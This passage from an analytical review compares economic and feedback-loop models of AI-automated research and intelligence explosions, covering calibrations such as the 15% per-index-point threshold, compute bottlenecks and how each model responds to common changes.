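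The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR rates each one on 16 features that make real work messy, and according to Tadepalli, the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November evaluations, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If 5% of research needed judgment that longer horizons never supplied, research output could not exceed about 2,200 times the human level, and progress would eventually slow as ideas kept getting harder to find. The model rules this out by assuming that each improvement in technology shrinks the share of research that only humans can do by the same percentage forever. It also sets no upper limit on efficiency, although one must exist because every task takes some computation.

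A less extreme error in one input wouldn't overturn the capability result. The capability returns are 1.37 with k at 0.52 and 1.35 with σ at 0, but 0.53 with both changes.

### Compute for experiments and training

The model does not include experiment compute. Tadepalli describes the paper as a theory of what AI labor could contribute to an explosion, and says that shortages of experiment or training compute could still prevent one.

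Even a moderate dependence on experiments would matter, because the efficiency returns are close to 1. With the Cobb-Douglas form and the one-third weight on labor that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36, and capability returns to 1.15.

Tadepalli allows for experiments indirectly, in the highest estimate of growth in research input. That estimate counts past growth in experiment compute as well as staff, which gives 1.15 a year instead of 0.86 and puts the efficiency returns at 0.80. This corrects only the historical estimate, but Tadepalli still assumes that all research input could grow with AI labor in the future, including the part that needs more chips.

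Training compute affects the model's results only through software's share of horizon growth. If software gains depended on growing experiment compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume, that share would shrink once the supply of chips stopped growing. The wide margin on capability could offset part of that reduction, but there is almost no margin on efficiency.

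## The feedback-loop models of Cunningham and Davidson

Two models from 2026 measure how strongly each part of AI development responds to the others, then use those measurements to test whether the whole feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. They don't assume in advance which input is scarce. A shortage of chips, people or data weakens one part of the loop, but a strong response elsewhere can make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to AI research and calibrate it with published data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add other fields of research and the money that AI earns.

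### Multiplying along a loop, adding across loops

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% gain in software efficiency raises AI capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of further software improvements by 0.3%. The loop from software to capability and back then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Software also affects its own progress directly, because past discoveries change how hard the next one is. In the usual equation for research progress, the strength of this second loop is 1 − β. With β at 0.8 it is 0.2, and the two loops add up to 0.8. A 1% gain in software then raises the flow of new gains by only 0.8%, so the growth rate falls. For the growth rate to rise, the total has to exceed 1:

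(1 − β) + (software → capability) × (capability → discovery) > 1

If this holds while staff, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed, Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration. As in Tadepalli's model, full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### How shortages weaken a link

Elasticities can change as AI improves, so the total can pass 1 for a while and then fall back. If agents can't choose good research directions, making them more capable mostly gives people more results to judge, and the link from capability to discovery weakens. A shortage of chips for experiments or for running agents also weakens this link. Too little data or training compute can weaken the link from software to capability, because a better training method then has less data or compute to use.

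Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model development than others. Suppose that two steps of a training run use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, but further improvements to it can save at most another 5% of the original total. The elasticity of overall efficiency to that step has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. Progress then slows unless AI learns to improve the other step. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only get twice as fast.

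AI could also get rapidly better at optimizing code, and so at improving its own software, without getting much better at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### The 15% threshold

To calibrate the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single measure of research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

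(λ/β) × (capability → research effort) × (software → capability) > 1

The first term is r, the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They leave out the rapid recent growth of inference compute for coding agents, partly because the software estimate dates from 2024, before those agents mattered.

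The third term comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the elasticity about 6.5. Doubling software efficiency therefore adds 6.5 · ln 2, or about 4.5, points to the index. This assumes that better software raises capability as much as an equal increase in compute does. The assumption fails if software gains depend on scale.

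Only the middle term is missing, and the condition gives the value it needs:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each point on the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive. Such gains compound to a doubling over 4.5 points, so the threshold is met when each doubling of software doubles research effort, as in the simpler models when r is 1.

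For the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a time when studies had found no clear uplift, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Anthropic's research staff had reported a fourfold uplift, so the gain per point is

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087

or about 9%. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

### How easily the answer changes

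Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of software progress besides the one they use. Putting each into their formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives very different thresholds:

| Growth of software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5× a year | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
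| 3× a year | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5× a year | All of model development | 13% |
| 10× a year | All of model development | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But if the true uplift was twofold, the gain was only about 4% per point, too low to meet any threshold in the table.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, and Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. The respondents were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. They were asked about their own output, which is only part of research effort. If human labor has a weight of one third and experiment compute stays the same, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort by only about 3% per point.

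Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle term, without surveys. If the inputs combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by a number γ that measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies. Estimates of γ from 2023 range from 0.15 to 0.3. For the term to reach 15%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on inference if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. However, these estimates predate coding agents, and nobody has published the spending share.

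This second method leaves out a further loop, in which better software makes agents cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is currently weak. In a METR experiment on the nanoGPT speedrun, each 1% cut in training time cost about $2,500 in human labor. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress largely stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

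In a note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, according to METR. They consider the effect of capability on research the most uncertain link. They say none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What companies have measured

Survey estimates of uplift vary widely. METR's survey of technical workers found an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated their average gain at about 12 times in October 2026, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

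Even if these answers were accurate, they would not clearly pass the 15% threshold. If software triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, a slope of 6.5 implies a gain of 17 points a year, or about ten between March and October. A rise in uplift from 4 to 12 over ten points is 11% per point, which is above the earlier average but below 15%. Infobae reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal speedup for the company. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

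Estimates of the pace of progress are more useful because they cover the whole company. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

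Later estimates are similar. According to Zvi, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's November figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

METR's estimate also depends on how the data are analyzed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and 1.4 when models from every developer are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR said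 that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even full access left a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic has not disputed the overall finding. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He defends the redactions by saying that details of what is driving the speedup would help others go faster, and he promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

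### Putting METR's estimate into the model

METR's results are a better check on the missing term than the staff polls because they concern research as a whole. AI Futures calculated from them that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Since METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, software must account for the whole increase. If software normally improves 3-fold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, software supplies 42% of progress and would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as it would without AI.

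If doubling research effort doubles the speed of software progress (λ = 1), AI has therefore multiplied research effort by 2.7, an average gain of about 6% per point over 16 points. The average is probably lower, because Anthropic's unreleased models should score higher than Opus 4.8. The same calculation with software growing tenfold a year gives 5%, compared with a threshold of 7%. On both estimates the loop is too weak, though not by a wide margin. With λ at 0.5, both gains would double, passing the 7% threshold but not the 15% one.

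These are averages, and the latest point on the index may be worth much more than the first. But the index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check. Naam found that OpenAI's agents were improving far more slowly on the company's own research tasks, at 80% reliability, than benchmark trends predicted. If Anthropic's agents have the same problem, a point on the index adds less to research than it appears to, and some of METR's measured acceleration is the narrow kind that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

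Forecasters didn't expect effective compute to grow this fast so soon. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about halfway from the old rate to a tripled one, three years before that date.

### Research sectors that feed one another

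Davidson and colleagues' model has several research sectors, each with its own diminishing returns. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips allow more software experiments.

A simplified case with two sectors shows how this can produce acceleration when neither sector could do so alone. Suppose that improving each technology by 1% raises the flow of new discoveries by these amounts:

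| | Software discoveries | Chip discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% better chips | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Each sector would slow down on its own, since 0.8 and 0.7 are below 1. But suppose that software improves by 1% and chips by 1.19%. Software discoveries then rise by 1.04% and chip discoveries by 1.23%, each 1.04 times the improvement in that technology, so both growth rates rise. This common multiple is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. If better chips raised software discoveries by 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the eigenvalue would be 0.96 and growth would slow.

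The same condition applies to any number of sectors, and it can include the economy. When AI raises output, some of the extra money pays for more chips and research, as in GATE.

*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, a nontechnical Forethought piece based on work by two of the coauthors, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgments, not model results, but they suggest that studying software alone could miss the strongest loops.

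### Adding revenue to the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition in which AI earnings pay for compute, but they don't calibrate it. Their other figures allow a rough attempt. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. At 17 index points a year, that is about 6.5% more revenue per point. If each 1% of revenue buys 1% more compute, and compute has two thirds of the weight in research effort, the loops have these strengths:

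| Loop | Fourfold staff uplift | Twofold staff uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → research → software | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Capability → revenue → training compute | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Capability → revenue → research compute → software | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With the revenue loops included, the fourfold uplift that fell short before is enough, and a twofold uplift falls just below the threshold. The calculation almost certainly overstates the economic loops. Revenue grows partly because more people hear about AI and learn to use it, and most of the money for chips has come from investors rather than customers. New data centers take time to build, and local opposition got at least 20 projects in the United States canceled in the first three months of 2026. If METR is right, the extra revenue hasn't so far made Anthropic's training compute grow faster. Still, the calculation suggests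 that a result of 9% against a threshold of 15% is not reassuring if chip purchases keep rising with AI's earnings.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues simulate a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Their model, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity (infinite growth at a finite date) within six years.

The five percent covers the sectors that software research needs to keep going. Even that much automation could take some time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

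*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the coauthors' column in World Commerce Review, also gives a threshold of 13% task automation for fully explosive growth. The coauthors acknowledge that this figure depends on a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks, which rules out human work as a bottleneck.

With bottlenecks, adding AI workers helps less and less, which the column calls "endogenous dampening". If AI can do half of the tasks and σ between tasks is 0.5, then with one AI worker per person, 1% more AI workers raise output by 0.5%. At ten AI workers per person they raise it by 0.09%, and at a hundred by only 0.01%. Under Cobb-Douglas, the increase would be 0.5% for any number of AI workers.

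But bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. With σ still at 0.5, each halving of the share of tasks left to people quadruples the economy's maximum output with unlimited AI labor. If the halvings come faster as AI improves, that maximum can rise faster and faster. This is similar to Tadepalli's capability condition, and it depends on the same uncertain assumption that the last human tasks will be no harder to automate than earlier ones. A fixed 5% of automation outside software would not be enough in this case.

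### How long each trip round the loop takes

An elasticity measures how strongly one part of the loop responds to another, but not how long the response takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero. The time it takes to train models and build chip factories makes that hard to achieve, so models inspired by economics make a singularity look easier to reach than it is.

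This is a serious objection to treating the six-year figure as a literal date for a singularity, but a weaker objection to expecting very rapid progress. Suppose each trip round the loop takes three months, and software efficiency doubles on the first trip, quadruples on the second, rises eightfold on the third, and so on. Growth never becomes infinite, but after four trips, or one year, software efficiency is about 1,000 times higher.

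*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle limits acceleration once research is fast. It also extends the feedback loop to several organizations. If they share improvements, AI research as a whole can sustain acceleration even when no single company could. A calibration based on one company, such as the one above for Anthropic, could therefore underestimate the loop's strength across the industry.

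## How the models respond to the same changes

The ten models and families covered so far compare as follows:

| Model or family | Decisive input | What it holds fixed or leaves out | Milestone | Date or speed | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon trend and *AI 2027* timelines model | Autonomy | Separate terms for compute and ideas | Work-year horizon at 50%; superhuman coder | July 2028 with four-month doublings; 2027–2028 | Doubling time, required horizon, curvature |
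| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE | Effective compute | Autonomy as a separate variable | All cognitive tasks; all labor tasks in GATE | Late 2020s or early 2030s after updating; 2034 in GATE | Training requirement |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute | Research labor | One-month horizon at 50% | 2033 instead of 2029 | Future growth of compute |
| AI Futures Model | Autonomy, then experiment compute and taste | The wider economy | Automated coder | May 2028 (Kokotajlo's August 2026 values) | How much easier each horizon doubling gets |
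| Kwa's model | Effective compute | Separate research taste, full automation | 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 | β and the speed of automation |
| Returns models | Ideas | Compute fixed, AI does all research | Tenfold faster progress | About 17 months after full automation | r |
| Whitfill and Wu | Experiment compute | Compute fixed, AI does all research | Software intelligence explosion | Possible if σ is 2.6 and r is above 1, ruled out if σ is 0 | Whether experiments must grow with training runs |
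| Weakest-link models | Tasks left to people | Limits on AI labor | Maximum research speedup | At 90% automation, 10× if σ is 0 and 100× if σ is 0.5 | Automated share and σ between tasks |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | Compute and staff fixed, no experiment compute | Software intelligence explosion | 49% of draws | Growth of efficiency |
| Cunningham and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues | Strength of the whole feedback loop | Staff and chips fixed in the first model's calibration | Self-sustaining acceleration; singularity | Research gain of 9% per index point against 15% needed; within six years | Effect of AI capability on research |

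The dates in the first five rows can't be ranked because they refer to different milestones. An automated coder may still be bad at choosing research, while GATE's milestone includes manual work. Kwa treats taste and coding as one skill, so his 2032 date could refer to either an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Model. The forecasts were also made at different times. The third row's 2033 forecast was made in 2025 and assumes the old seven-month doubling time, whereas the November 2026 AI Futures update puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The last five rows contain no calendar dates.

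It is more informative to make the same change in every model and see what moves.

### Compute grows half as fast

Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of power or capital, or an economy too small to pay for more chips, could slow the growth of compute. If this growth halved in logarithmic terms, training compute would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold.

A pure horizon extrapolation gives the same date as before, because its only input is the release date. In the earlier example from Davidson's model, effective compute has to rise 10,000-fold and software efficiency triples every year. The crossing time rises from 3.4 years to

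4 / (0.35 + 0.48) = 4.8 years

This assumes that software keeps its own pace. Other assumptions about software give different delays:

| What happens to software | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year regardless | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Speeds up as AI takes over research tasks | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 3.4 years | 6.8 years |

Help from AI cuts the delay from 17 months to eight, because software contributes more of the progress late in the crossing. The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that software progress depends on experiment compute. The slowdown then causes a delay of more than three years.

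Kwa's model responds strongly too. In the middle case worked out earlier, halving compute growth from January 2026 moves 99% automation from late 2031 to mid-2037. Compute enters this model twice, in training and in research effort, where it has about three quarters of the weight, so software growth also slows, to less than twofold a year in the early 2030s. METR's sensitivity analysis doesn't show this effect because Kwa gave compute a single assumed path and varied only the other parameters.

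The AI Futures Model should fall in between. In most of its simulations, software supplies more than half of the progress toward general intelligence, but software progress also requires experiments. Slower chip growth could matter more after automation, because in some runs the intelligence explosion dies out before reaching superintelligence, which then requires more compute.

Halving compute growth has no effect on the models that hold chips fixed, but it weakens the economic feedback loops. In the rough calculation for Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loops added up to 1.3 with a fourfold staff uplift. If each 1% of extra revenue bought only 0.5% more compute, the total would be about 0.9, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

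### The task horizon stops growing

If instead chips and software keep improving but agents never manage longer tasks than they do now, a horizon extrapolation gives no date. Neither the returns models nor Whitfill and Wu's model can represent this change, because they start after AI has taken over all research, which may never happen in that case.

In Tadepalli's model, if AI never automates more than half of research tasks, research output levels off at 5.9 times what people would produce alone. Efficiency progress then slows, and with λ = 1 and efficiency returns of 1.07, each doubling takes about 1.9 times as long as the last.

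Kwa's model and Davidson's don't include a horizon whose growth could be stopped, so a user would have to freeze the automated share by hand. If the share were frozen at its January 2026 level in Kwa's middle case, research output in 2035 would still be about 190 times today's level, compared with 700 times without the freeze. Output can grow that much in this model without any further gain in autonomy, which is hard to believe if agents can't run most of the experiments the available chips allow.

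If time horizons stalled, the effect on the AI Futures Model would depend on the version. A version that forecasts from time horizons would never reach the automated coder. AI could still speed up research by choosing better experiments, because the model ties research taste to effective compute. The August version extrapolates coding uplift, so its forecast would change only if uplift stalled too.

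In Whitfill and colleagues' model, horizons are an output and nothing depends on them. If horizons stalled, software would keep improving at the pace set by compute, and the stall would contradict the equation that links horizons to effective compute.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which AI's earnings pay for more training compute. This loop could survive a stall because it bypasses research. At the strength of 0.4 estimated earlier, it could not sustain acceleration by itself, and it would be weaker still if customers paid mainly for agents that can work longer.

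### Ideas get harder to find

The third change, a higher β, again has no effect on a pure horizon extrapolation. It also doesn't affect the ceilings in the weakest-link models, which are limits on how much research people and AI can do, not on how much progress that research yields.

Raising β by a quarter, with today's pace as the starting point, has these effects elsewhere:

| Model | Quantity | Before | After |
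|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Horizon doubling time | 4 months | 4.4 months |
| Chan and colleagues | Time until progress is ten times as fast | 17 months | 45 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Central value of r | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's August values | Change in length of each uplift doubling | 10% shorter | 4% longer |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.86 |
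| Cunningham and colleagues | Research gain needed per index point | 15% | 19% |

Three of these models switch from acceleration to fading. With Chan and colleagues' central values, progress still accelerates, but software efficiency would have to rise about 20-million-fold before progress was ten times as fast, and efficiency might reach its limits first.

The effect on the date of automation is smaller. In Kwa's simulations, a β of 0.9, roughly 40% above the middle of his range, moves the median date from 2032 to 2034. Rising compute and automation keep adding research effort, which offsets much of the extra difficulty. GATE's date should also move little, because most progress in that model comes from investment in chips.

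With the revenue loops included, the total for Cunningham and colleagues' model falls only from 1.3 to 1.1. Buying more training compute doesn't require new ideas, so the loop through training compute keeps its full strength.

### What sets the date and what sets the speed

Autonomy mostly determines *when* AI automates research. While people still do some of the tasks, those tasks limit the pace of progress, and longer horizons are the main way to hand more of them to AI. After full automation, the pace depends mostly on the returns to ideas and on how well AI labor can substitute for experiment compute.

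This division has several exceptions. For Whitfill and colleagues, compute growth determines the date. In Kwa's model, changing either β or compute growth moves the date by years, because automation depends on software that researchers still have to discover. Ideas also affected the date in the AI Futures Model, where adding diminishing returns, which the previous version lacked, helped make the forecast later.

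Tadepalli's model is an exception in the other direction, because in it AI never takes over the last research tasks, so autonomy has to keep improving for as long as the acceleration lasts.

### Disagreements about facts

Some disagreements would disappear if everyone had the same measurements. Whether Cunningham and colleagues' condition holds depends on which estimate of software progress is used. The disagreement over the value of β is another example, because published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

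Kwa names two key uncertainties behind the dates. One is the measurement of software progress, and the other is what share of real research tasks a given level of effective compute translates into. Both are factual questions, but the second is much harder to measure.

The value of the elasticity σ is also an empirical question, but more data on staff and chips would not settle it unless researchers also learned how large experiments need to be.

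### Disagreements about structure

Forecasters who agreed on all these numbers could still disagree about which processes a model should include, most clearly in the case of research taste. AI Futures expects better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, so it gives taste its own variable. In Tadepalli's model, an AI with far better taste than any person is only more efficient at one task, choosing research directions, and this can't make up for a task that AI can't do. Kwa's model leaves out superhuman taste. Measuring β would not reconcile the three models, but evidence on whether better choices can replace experiments would help.

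Another structural question is whether AI can ever do *all* research. Allowing this moved the date in Kwa's model by about 20 months, although Kwa calls the 105% ceiling behind that shift "somewhat arbitrary". Full automation may matter less for the chance of an explosion. Tadepalli finds that both conditions hold in 49% of draws and the efficiency condition holds in 56%. Only the efficiency condition would matter after full automation, so removing the human tasks would raise the chance of an explosion by seven percentage points. That comparison leaves out the jump in research speed when the last human task disappears, and Tadepalli cautions that full automation needs a different model.

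Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, because his own model omits horizons, taste and full automation and still gives a date in the early 2030s. This is some evidence that a model's structure affects its dates less than it seems to. But his simplifications shift the date in opposite directions, so the two models may agree partly by chance. He also thinks it isn't feasible to test his model on data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

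The models also differ on whether compute can grow during the acceleration. Tadepalli holds chips fixed because an explosion would probably be too short for new ones to matter, and Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements require years of manufacturing and construction. The AI Futures Model lets the supply of chips keep rising, and in the economic feedback models, AI's earnings pay for more.

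Whether it is reasonable to assume a fixed stock of chips depends on how long the acceleration takes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be only 1.6 times as large after five months, so treating it as fixed is a fair approximation for a very fast explosion. It would be more than five times as large after the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation. When r is 0.8, the fixed-chip equation takes nine years to produce ten doublings of software efficiency, and companies would surely add chips in that time. Fixed compute is therefore least realistic in the cases where the returns models predict that progress will fade.
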